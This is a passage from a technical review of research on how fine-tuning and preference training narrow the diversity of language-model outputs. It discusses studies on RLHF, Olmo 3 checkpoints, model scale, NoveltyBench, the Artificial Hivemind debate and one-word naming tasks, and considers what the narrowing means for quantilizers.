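- Best-of-16, which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, with no further training.

For general instructions, they used SFT and RLHF models that another team had built on LLaMA 7B. They did not measure the diversity of the pretrained model, so their results show the diversity lost during RLHF but not any lost during SFT.

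The first experiments tested how well each system handled inputs unlike its training data. The summarizers summarized news articles, and the instruction-followers carried out requests with several linked steps. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer. RLHF outperformed SFT on every test and was the best method for following instructions, but best-of-16 was the best for summarizing.

On news articles, all three summarizers got worse by about the same amount, and RLHF stayed ahead of SFT because it had started ahead. Only on the multi-step instructions did RLHF clearly lose less performance than SFT. People often cite this paper for the finding that RLHF generalizes better than SFT, which is true if that means performing better on new kinds of input, but doubtful if it means losing less performance on them. The news result also depends on the judge. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4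 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24 per cent of the time and the SFT summary 8 per cent of the time, while human raters preferred each of them 30 per cent of the time. With so few articles this could be chance, but it is a reason to be cautious about the size of RLHF's lead.

The diversity results are much clearer. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. They measured per-input diversity among the 16 summaries of each post and averaged it over the posts. They measured across-input diversity in a collection with one summary of each post.

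On LLaMA, RLHF sharply reduced the diversity of outputs for the same input, both in wording and in the distance between embeddings. Kirk and colleagues give exact figures for a parallel experiment in which they trained five sizes of OPT, an older family of pretrained models. The scores below are for the smallest and largest, with 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters. EAD (expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams) measures diversity of wording, and the average distance between pairs of embeddings measures diversity of meaning.

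| | 125M, SFT | 125M, RLHF | 6.7B, SFT | 6.7B, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per input, wording | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Per input, meaning | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Across inputs, wording | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Across inputs, meaning | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

An average distance of 0.06 means that the 16 summaries were nearly identical. This removes nearly all the choice from methods that draw many candidates for a single task, such as quantilization.

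The evidence for a loss across inputs is weaker. The gap disappeared in the largest OPT model. It was small in LLaMA, although Kirk and colleagues believe it was the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF pushes a model towards the same kind of text whatever the input. Best-of-16 used the same reward model and kept about as much diversity across inputs as SFT, or more, on the wording and embedding measures. So any narrowing came from training on the reward, not simply from preferring high-scoring summaries.

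Two results limit how far the finding generalizes. The inference-classifier score, which counts contradictions and entailments, fell substantially in OPT but showed no meaningful difference in LLaMA. Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in their initial diversity tests on the instruction-following models. They suspect that their measures suit short outputs and that RLHF's longer answers distorted the comparison. Even if they are right, the main finding still rests on summaries. A summary has to stick to its source, so there are fewer good, distinct outputs to lose than with an open question.

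### Whether better answers have to be less varied

Kirk and colleagues suspect that this trade-off is partly fundamental and partly a defect of current methods. They think there is probably a limit to how much performance and diversity one model can combine, but that existing methods fall short of it.

One of Kirk and colleagues' own experiments supports the second half of that view. If training reached the optimum of its objective, a larger β (the weight of the KL penalty) would keep the model closer to the SFT model and so preserve more of its variety. They tried values from 0.01 to 1. Larger penalties made the summaries generally worse, as expected, but also less varied, so training must have ended some distance from that optimum. They trained only the last fifth of each network's layers, which saves computing power but may also have left the model too inflexible to match its target.

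Another hint is that best-of-16 produced better summaries than RLHF from the same SFT model and reward model, without further training. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the 16 samples, so its probability can rise by at most a factor of 16, the same cap as for a quantilizer with q of 1/16. In this one task, choosing among a varied model's outputs worked better than training that reduced the variety. However, best-of-16 requires sixteen times as much sampling, and it did worse than RLHF at following instructions.

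Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, examined the problem with newer models and more methods. Starting from the pretrained models Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, they compared SFT with two reinforcement learning methods, RLHF and GRPO, and three methods that need no reinforcement learning, DPO, KTO and ORPO. They trained the models on one domain and tested them on another, going from Reddit posts to news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence.

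Some of their results match those of Kirk and colleagues. When Llama was trained only on Reddit data, its summaries of news articles beat the reference 36 per cent of the time after SFT and 59 per cent after SFT followed by GRPO. For Olmo, the rates were 39 and 43 per cent, so the size of GRPO's advantage depends heavily on the model. The judge was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

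Pseudo-labelling mattered more than the choice of method. A larger teacher model writes an answer to each prompt in the new domain, and training treats that answer as preferred and the original human answer as rejected. With pseudo-labels for the news articles, Llama's win rate rose to 83 per cent after plain SFT, and to between 78 and 84 per cent with DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO. But Karouzos and colleagues found that pseudo-labelling caused mode collapse. They measured the diversity of the summaries much as Kirk and colleagues had, with 16 samples for each of 500 prompts.

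This study also found a trade-off between quality and variety, but it depended more on the training data than on the algorithm. In Kirk and colleagues' study, SFT gave weaker but more varied outputs, whereas here it gave the best news summaries when the model learned from a teacher's answers. One explanation is that any method will narrow a model's outputs if it strongly favours a single source of good answers. The loss would then be common but not inevitable. Showing that a model can have both quality and variety would require training it on varied answers as good as the teacher's, which neither paper did.

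### Olmo 3: three routes from one pretrained model

In their later study of Olmo 3, which also appeared in 2026, Karouzos and colleagues could compare tuned models with the pretrained original at every stage. The developers of Olmo 3 released not only the finished models but also the intermediate versions, or checkpoints, along with the training data. The study covers 13 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on three routes from one pretrained model:

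- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. SFT used about 2.3 million worked examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO followed, and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models.
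- **RL-Zero** models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. There are six of them, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mix.

Karouzos and colleagues gave each model 15 tasks, ranging from news summaries and school mathematics to story writing and questions on contested values. They drew 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 and removed the Think models' reasoning so that the scores cover only final answers. The table shows how much each stage changed the mean distance between embeddings, as a share of the pretrained model's score and averaged over the 15 tasks.

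| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Both full training routes leave a little over a third of the original diversity. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to about 1.8, and in story writing it fell from 6.9 to 2.6. A judge model preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the pretrained model's 97 per cent of the time, so the stories were better as well as more alike. The study separately examines how much of the loss consists of good answers by looking at correct outputs alone.

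Both finished models kept more than half of their original diversity on geometry problems, but only about a fifth on XSum, a set of news articles for one-sentence summaries, and PRISM, a set of people's conversations with models about values and controversial topics. XSum and PRISM share almost no text with the tuning data, so memorizing the tests can't explain those losses.

Outputs became more similar in meaning even where their wording became more varied. On story prompts, the Think model's embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its wording score (EAD) rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Judged by distinct words alone, its stories would seem more than three times as diverse after tuning. The finished Think model had a higher wording score than the pretrained model on ten of the 15 tasks, but on school mathematics and code writing, both wording and meaning became less varied.

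On PRISM, the inference classifier detected slightly more contradiction than agreement among the pretrained model's answers to the same prompt, and the same was true for the finished Think model. The finished Instruct model's answers agreed slightly more than they contradicted each other. Karouzos and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the Think model was expressing several real points of view or was just inconsistent.

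All of these scores describe common answers better than rare ones. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent has only a 15 per cent chance of appearing among 16 samples. The study also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes unlikely tokens even less likely, and used top-p sampling at 0.95, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. Under these settings, some rare good answers would be impossible to sample from either the pretrained or the tuned model. The study is strong evidence that tuning removed most of the ordinary variety, but it provides little direct evidence about the effect on rare answers.

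Comparing the models at the same settings may slightly understate the loss, because the pretrained model's average embedding distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32 at its recommended temperature of 1.

### The order of training

Instruct training began from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62 per cent of the pretrained model's diversity. Ignoring this starting point can make SFT look less damaging on the Instruct route than on the Think route in the table of averages. In training order, the Instruct route's diversity went from 100 per cent to 38, back up to 62 after the second round of SFT, down to 39 after DPO and finally to 34.

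The figure of −38 per cent therefore combines a large loss with a substantial gain. The second round of SFT increased diversity on 13 of the 15 tasks. Individual tasks took very different paths, as these embedding distances show:

| Task | Pretrained | After Think SFT | After Instruct SFT | After DPO | Finished Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
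| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| School mathematics | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Hard requests from real users | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Each tuning stage reduces diversity in some cases but not in others. On the questions about misconceptions, one round of SFT removed two thirds of the diversity, another restored nearly all of what had been lost, and DPO then cut diversity in half. On school mathematics, DPO increased diversity, but reinforcement learning removed more than DPO had added. On the requests from real users, the second round of SFT slightly reduced diversity.

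The rise during the second round fits the idea that SFT reproduces the breadth of its examples, since those examples came from more sources. It doesn't show that the pretrained model's lost answers came back, because the model could equally have learned new variety from the new examples, and the average distance between answers would look the same. This matters for a quantilizer because a base distribution whose original unusual ideas have been replaced by those of a few other language models may have a respectable diversity score and still lack the desired answer.

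### Which stage to blame

Other researchers have tried to identify which stage of tuning causes the loss. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony and colleagues examined how each step of a typical tuning pipeline changes a model's diversity. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony's team traced the loss in creative tasks to the step that trains on rewards, while another team found the steepest drop in storytelling at DPO. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, by Dang and colleagues (2025), attributes the loss to SFT. In their experiments, as SFT went on, models became more likely to solve a problem on a single try but less likely to solve it at least once in many tries, and reinforcement learning did not repair this.

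These results are probably compatible, despite appearing to conflict, because each team studied different tasks and a different pipeline. The Olmo 3 results show how much findings can vary even within a single model family. A stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left, and on the Think route, SFT had removed most of it before DPO began. Dang and colleagues' result also concerns reasoning problems, where answers that differ are often wrong.

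Even the Olmo 3 comparison cannot separate the effect of DPO from the effects of its training data and the model's starting point. DPO removed 23 of the 62 points that the Instruct model still had, or 37 per cent, but only 4 of the Think model's 38, or about 11 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference mostly to the state of each model before DPO. If a model's answers are already similar, the preferred and rejected ones are too, which leaves DPO little contrast to train on. That is plausible, but the data also differed. Both rounds of DPO drew on the same pool of prompts, but the Instruct version added conversations with several turns and pairs that GPT models had judged.

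Two more training runs would help considerably to separate them. One would train the pretrained model on the Instruct SFT examples without the Think stage first. The other would train both SFT models on the same DPO data. Karouzos and colleagues list direct tests of training data as future work and describe the link between data and collapse as a correlation.

Springer and colleagues ran a smaller controlled test of the effect of training data. From SimpleStories, a collection of two million synthetic short stories labelled by topic and writer persona, they built training sets of about 200,000 stories each that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Other sets covered 8, 12 or 23 personas. They then fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set and used a second language model to label the stories the tuned models wrote.

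With ordinary SFT, more diverse training data led to more diverse output. The method and the number of examples stayed the same, so the breadth of the data must have caused the difference. This is the best evidence that narrow data alone can cause the loss, at least during SFT. However, the experiment used short synthetic stories with labelled attributes, where breadth is easy to define and control, whereas a real tuning set mixes thousands of kinds of request.

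Reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO left 93 per cent of the diversity in place in the RL-Zero models. This does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless or that the earlier stages cause all the loss, because most of these models had changed fairly little, and a model that barely changes will keep its variety. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of the school mathematics problems on a single try, compared with 56 per cent for the pretrained model and 93 per cent for the finished Think model. Nothing in their training rewarded good stories, and judges rated their stories about level with the pretrained model's.

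RL-Zero did reduce diversity somewhat where the reward was most specific. The model trained on instruction following kept 99 per cent of the original diversity on average, while the one trained on code kept 88 per cent. On the Instruct route, reinforcement learning cut diversity on school mathematics by 37 per cent of the pretrained model's score, the largest loss at any single stage outside SFT in that subject or most others. Since the checker rewards all correct solutions equally, the samples must have lost wrong answers, rare correct ones, or both.

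### Larger models lose more

Most of these experiments used models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. Springer and colleagues studied the effect of model size by comparing pretrained models with their official instruction-tuned versions, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for Qwen2.5 and from 1 to 70 billion for Llama 3. The two models in each pair have the same architecture and pretraining data.

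Every model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time". A judge model gave each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, such as its genre, its location and the main character's name. Springer and colleagues averaged the entropy of the labels across the attributes. A higher score means more varied stories.

Larger pretrained models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models wrote less varied stories, so the gap between pretrained and tuned models widened with size. In an earlier benchmark, too, larger tuned models could be less diverse. Comparing the same models before and after tuning shows that this does not come from pretraining, since diversity increased with size before tuning.

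Springer and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by prompting tuned models to brainstorm ideas before writing, or to write several different stories in one conversation. The second approach helped more, and with it the Llama models' diversity was roughly constant across model sizes. Even then, every tuned model was still much less diverse than its pretrained counterpart.

Their explanation is that larger models fit their tuning data more closely, and so reproduce its narrow range of stories more faithfully. If that is right, training methods that fit the data better will make the problem worse.

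The trend with size may partly reflect differences in tuning, because the companies that released these models may not have used the same tuning data or methods for every size. The prompts also differed. The pretrained models were given opening words to continue, while the tuned models were given a request, and some of the pretrained models' variety surely came from off-topic text. But off-topic text is unlikely to explain why the larger tuned models were less varied than the smaller ones.

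Springer and colleagues also pretrained and tuned three models of their own, with the same recipe at each size. Here the gap is clear but the trend is not:

| Parameters | Pretrained | After SFT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 |

Entropy is logarithmic, so a fall of 1.68 cuts the effective number of settings, names or genres to between a third and a fifth of what it was, depending on the base. But the tuned models' diversity hardly changed with size, and the gap between base and tuned versions was widest for the middle-sized model. All three models are very small by current standards and span a narrow range of sizes, so this result doesn't refute the trend in Qwen and Llama. However, the evidence for that trend comes from models whose tuning the researchers did not control.

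Kirk and colleagues' OPT results are consistent with a modest effect of model size. Diversity per input after SFT fell slightly as the models grew, and the largest RLHF model was the least varied of the five by a clear margin. If the trend continues to much larger models, results from 7-billion-parameter models will understate how much tuning reduces diversity in the models people would want to use as a base distribution.

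### Comparison with groups of people

Answers can vary without representing different ways of thinking. Suppose someone asks 150 people what colour they associate with the word "obligation". If each person picks a colour at random, the answers will vary widely, but the people don't differ in any lasting way. They would differ in a lasting way if half of them always said grey and the other half always said red.

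Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used this distinction to compare language models with human groups. They asked models for the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, twice for each of 150 simulated people. Their score compares the distance between one simulated person's two answers with the distance between different people's answers. If the average distance is 10 units within a person and 30 between people, the score is |10 − 30|/√2, or about 14. If both distances are 30, the score is zero, even though answers vary just as much between people. Real participants in an earlier experiment scored 15.8.

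A second task was to judge which of two things is more like a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a group contains more than one underlying concept of each animal or politician. In human data, the estimate was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, about whom people disagree more.

The researchers created simulated people by either raising the temperature or giving the model a persona with a race, gender, home town, age and occupation. They also tried placing unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question, to check whether any added randomness would be enough.

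Murthy and colleagues found that no model came close to human diversity, and that models trained on preferences were generally less diverse than matching models without that training. Only one of their five pairs, Llama 2 and its chat version, included a model with only pretraining. In the other four, both models had been instruction-tuned, and one had then been trained further on preferences, mostly from AI judges. As with Kirk and colleagues, most of the evidence therefore concerns losses from the later stages of tuning.

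These tasks are quite different from finding a good plan or a new proof. No one's choice of colour for "obligation" is better than anyone else's, so the study can't show whether good answers were lost. It does compare the models with groups of people, an outside standard that comparisons between models lack. The pretrained Llama 2 also fell short of the human groups, so on tasks like these, undoing the effects of tuning would still leave a model with less real disagreement than a group of people has.

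## Benchmarks of released models

Companies rarely release the pretrained versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't compare those models before and after tuning. They can ask a released model the same question many times and see how much its answers vary, and researchers have done this with more than a hundred models. They found that released models give a narrow range of answers, usually narrower than that of groups of people. These results don't establish that tuning is the cause, since the range could have been just as narrow when pretraining ended.

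### Counting answers worth having

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures how many different answers a model gives, ignoring differences that wouldn't matter to a user. The team wrote 100 of the benchmark's 1,100 prompts. These cover random choices (roll a make-believe 20-sided die), facts with many right answers (a capital city in Africa), creative writing (a riddle) and opinions (the best car to get in 2023). The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-4o selected them for allowing several good answers, and its judgments matched human labels on 85 of the 100 prompts the team checked.

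Each model answers each prompt ten times, in separate conversations, at temperature 1. A classifier then puts two answers in the same group if a user would gain nothing from seeing both, so a story with the same plot but renamed characters counts as a repeat. To build the classifier, the team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a small language model on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. It matched the human labels 79 per cent of the time according to the paper's main text, but 71 per cent according to an appendix.

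The classifier goes through the answers in order and compares each one with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The distinct score is the final number of groups, from 1 to 10.

A second score, called utility, takes quality into account and assumes a user with limited patience. After reading each answer, the user asks for another with probability p, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. An answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing, however good it is. A new answer is worth its quality uᵢ, which a reward model rates from 1 to 10. If nᵢ is 1 for a new answer and 0 for a repeat, the score for k answers is

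utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ nᵢ uᵢ

The fraction in front makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose a model gives five answers to the question of how a town might reduce traffic:

| Answer | Quality | New? | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge drivers to enter the centre | 8 | Yes | 0.297 | 2.38 |
| The same charge, explained better | 9 | No | 0.238 | 0 |
| The same charge again | 8 | No | 0.190 | 0 |
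| Pay drivers to stay away | 6 | Yes | 0.152 | 0.91 |
| The same charge again | 7 | No | 0.122 | 0 |

The distinct score is 2 and the utility is 3.29. If the model had suggested paying drivers in its second answer instead of its fourth, the utility would have been 3.81, because fewer users would have given up before seeing it.

Zhang and colleagues tested twenty models, the newest from early 2025. The table lists about half of them, from most to least varied, with sizes in billions of parameters where the developer has published them.

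| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

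The leading commercial models of the time gave fewer than three different answers in ten tries. Their utility scores were also very low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly more than 2.24, which is what a model would score by giving the same perfect answer ten times.

Smaller models usually gave more varied answers, but the largest Llama model's answers were more varied than the 70-billion-parameter model's, and GPT-4o's were slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini's. The Llama models came from three releases, so their tuning may have differed as well as their size. The general pattern fits Springer and colleagues' results on size, but NoveltyBench includes no pretrained models for comparison.

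The results for the two smallest models show that the distinct score should be read alongside a measure of quality. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers of all twenty models, yet its utility was below that of the 405-billion-parameter Llama, so many of its extra answers must have been poor. Gemma 2 2B's answers were also very varied, and it had the highest utility of the twenty. When Zhang and colleagues set p to zero, so that only the first answer counted, the larger Gemma and Llama models did better, but their lead shrank or vanished as p rose.

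Small differences between models probably don't mean much, given how often the classifier errs. If it wrongly separated a fifth of equivalent pairs at random, a model whose answers were all equivalent would still score about 2 distinct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.76 suggests that such errors are rarer, at least for near-copies. They could still account for a gap of half an answer between models, but hardly for the gap between two answers and six.

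### Similarity within and between models

Many researchers skip the classifier and measure how close the answers' embeddings are. The best-known study of this kind is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to KQED. Jiang and colleagues built the Infinity-Chat dataset from about 26,000 open-ended requests in WildChat. They kept harmless English requests of 15 to 200 characters and used GPT-4o to help pick out the open-ended ones and sort them into six categories, such as brainstorming, and 17 subcategories.

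For the main results, 25 models answered each of 100 prompts 50 times, at temperature 1 and with top-p at 0.9. Jiang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, which is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt, the average similarity was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor involving time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers and described two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

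Whether 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different prompts, which score about 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that almost any two sensible answers to one request would score higher than that, because they share a topic, a language and much of their vocabulary. They propose a baseline of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

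Schaeffer and colleagues looked for such pairs among answers from 43 of the models in the original study, which Jiang's team had shared with them. They found the pairs in two ways:

- They grouped the embeddings into clusters, for 50 prompts, and paired answers from different clusters. The median similarity was 0.72, and 32 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8.
- They had an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, read the answers to 15 prompts and label the core idea of each. The median similarity of answers with different ideas was 0.70, and 20 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8.

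One should therefore expect a similarity of 0.7 between two different ideas, and 0.8 isn't far above that. This baseline may be a little too high, because it comes from models that may share a writing style. If different ideas written by people were less similar, the models would again look more repetitive.

Much repetition remains after the correction. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate of 20 to 32 per cent for pairs with different ideas. If every same-idea pair exceeds 0.8, these rates imply that 43 to 52 per cent of all pairs share an idea. If some same-idea pairs fall below 0.8, the share is higher. For comparison, two responses from a model with only two equally common ideas per prompt would share an idea 50 per cent of the time. The 43 to 52 per cent estimate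 is rough because the rates behind it come from somewhat different prompts and models.

The time metaphors have one dominant image and a long tail of uncommon ones, so they do not fall into two clusters either. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 of them from 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. In the original data from 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. Of twelve topics that the team had chosen in advance, including love, travel and food, time had the most similar answers within each model.

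Much of the long tail of rare images comes from a minority of answers that listed several metaphors. Of the 37 images in the newer data, 26 never appeared in an answer that gave only one. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 per cent used the river. Models can evidently produce the unusual images, but they seldom use one when they give only one metaphor.

Jiang and colleagues also took the 1,250 answers to each prompt, found the 50 most alike, and counted how many of the 25 models had contributed to them. The average was about eight. The number would be 1 if every model had its own distinct way of answering, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is closer to the lower figure. The measure has no baseline, because nobody knows what the number would be for 25 different people.

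The critique's most serious point is that absence of human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models might use the metaphor about as often as people do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They also dispute the original paper's view that any remedy must come from training, since rewording the prompt raised measured diversity. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish an Artificial Hivemind, but they don't claim that none exists.

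Jiang and colleagues revised their paper on 6 October 2026, shortly after the critique appeared. They softened some of the wording but still describe a "pronounced" effect and "strikingly similar" outputs from different models. In the discussion, they accept that some convergence is statistically expected, that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple, and that embeddings may miss part of what makes creative answers differ.

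Independent evidence supports that last concern. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 90 pairs of Infinity-Chat answers for similarity of meaning. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.42 with embedding similarity, compared with 0.61 for a method that used the same embedding model but matched the answers sentence by sentence. Two long answers on one topic can have close embeddings even when their specific contents differ a lot.

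Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on 279 prompts, with at least 30 answers from each model to each prompt. The average embedding distance was 0.10 between two answers from the same model, 0.18 between answers from different models, and 0.90 between randomly chosen answers to any prompts. On a scale from 0 (different models are as far apart as random answers) to 1 (they are as close as repeated answers from one model), the result is 0.905. Sentence matching gives 0.805 and measures of shared wording give 0.34 to 0.51, so the models tend to make similar points in different words.

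The 0.905 figure has the same weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the Hivemind paper, because most of the random pairs answer different prompts. If two different ideas on the same prompt were 0.3 apart, using that distance in place of 0.90 would lower the score to about 0.62, which is still a substantial overlap between models.

### Comparisons with people

NoveltyBench is one of the few benchmarks that include human answers to the same prompts given to models. Eight members of the team each answered the 100 prompts they had written, and Zhang and colleagues compared these answers with eight samples per prompt from each of Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. The people's answers were more varied than any model's. When asked to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, the people suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Five of GPT-4o's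 answers were Silver Mist, Silvermist twice, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. The eight people all worked or studied at one institution, so a more mixed group would probably have varied more. The models roughly matched the people's variety only when asked repeatedly for a different answer, with their earlier answers kept in the context.

This compares one model with eight people, and a single person might well have recommended the same car eight times. The comparison is fair when the model is used in place of a whole population, as when it advises millions of users or supplies a quantilizer with candidates. For an assistant advising one user, consistent answers are not a fault.

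Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, gave three standard creativity tests to many people and many models, counting each model as one participant. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* reports that answers from commercial models were much more alike than people's on these tests. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, reports that the models matched or exceeded people on individual tasks. A model can therefore look creative to someone who reads one of its answers, even though most other models would have written something similar.

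The same distinction may explain an apparent conflict about model size. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* found that larger models score higher on tests of divergent creativity, with gains that shrink as the models grow. These tests rate how unusual the ideas are, whereas NoveltyBench counts how many different ideas a model produces in separate attempts. A larger model could suggest a more unusual use for a brick than a smaller model does, but still suggest that same use to every user.

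*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) is the largest comparison and uses the simplest task. Models were asked to name a tree, a tool, a cheese and so on, in one word. Earlier versions covered 44 models and 31 prompts. The October 2026 version covers 96 prompts and 105 models from more than twenty developers, including recent models such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model answered most of the prompts eight times. Because the answers are single words, Parikh could count exact matches without embeddings or a judge.

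In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80 per cent of the models' answers, and in the median category the top word made up 58 per cent. For trees, 95 per cent of the answers were "oak", and for tools, 95 per cent were "hammer". When the prompt was to pick any word, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". Models that avoided the top answer mostly agreed on the next one. For condiments, 91 per cent of the answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard".

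The one-word limit doesn't explain this. Parikh also ran the prompts without it and found that oak led the other trees by as much as before, although the results for categories of famous people changed. The models also weren't just choosing the most common word. Only 14 of the 96 categories had a top answer that was also the most frequent in ordinary text among all the answers the models gave.

Parikh compared the models with people using published surveys from around 2004, in which American undergraduates listed members of a category. Twenty of the survey categories matched those given to the models, and Parikh counted only each student's first response. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. When listing trees, for example, 31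 per cent of the students named oak first. In the 14 categories with complete data, with one vote per model, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

Some answers that are common among people were nearly absent from the models' answers. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14 per cent of the students, but models gave it only 3 times in 828 answers. The two procedures are only loosely comparable, because the students wrote long lists and the models gave one word each. The comparison still partly addresses the objection about missing human baselines, since the models clearly exaggerate the human favourites on these questions.

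Parikh's categories also avoid much of the trouble with quality, since an orange is as correct an answer as an apple. The narrowing there does remove valid answers. But losing some of them matters little when they are all equally good, and naming a fruit is very different from proposing a research idea.

Phi-4, a small open model, gave the widest range of answers in the census, and 32 per cent of its answers appeared in no other model's output. Parikh checked 22 of these unique answers by hand and judged only 15 valid, even though the task was easy. Most of the invalid answers were words from outside the category, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather.

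### Whether newer models are narrower

NoveltyBench's scores date from early 2025, but other measurements suggest that newer models repeat themselves at least as much. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including several from 2025 and 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with the original Hivemind results, although a prompt asking for a metaphor may produce more similar answers than most.

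Two studies tracked the change over time, and their results partly conflict. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested models from three years of releases on the 100 Infinity-Chat prompts and the Alternate Uses Task, a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Diversity, measured by embedding similarity, fell significantly over that period, and the paper suggests that models are converging on the same creative content.

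Qiu and colleagues compared releases from 2024, 2025 and 2026 in five families of open models, using 25 measures of content, wording and style. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 that changed significantly.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Qiu and colleagues also found that different models' embeddings had moved 10 per cent closer together, in line with the findings of Patel's team. Many of the differences that grew were in style, and the largest was in how models end their replies. The evidence on content conflicts. Sentence matching showed models moving 9.6 per cent further apart, perhaps in part because their answers had come to differ more in length. A quantilizer that draws from a single model depends on the variety within that model,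 which has shrunk according to both approaches.

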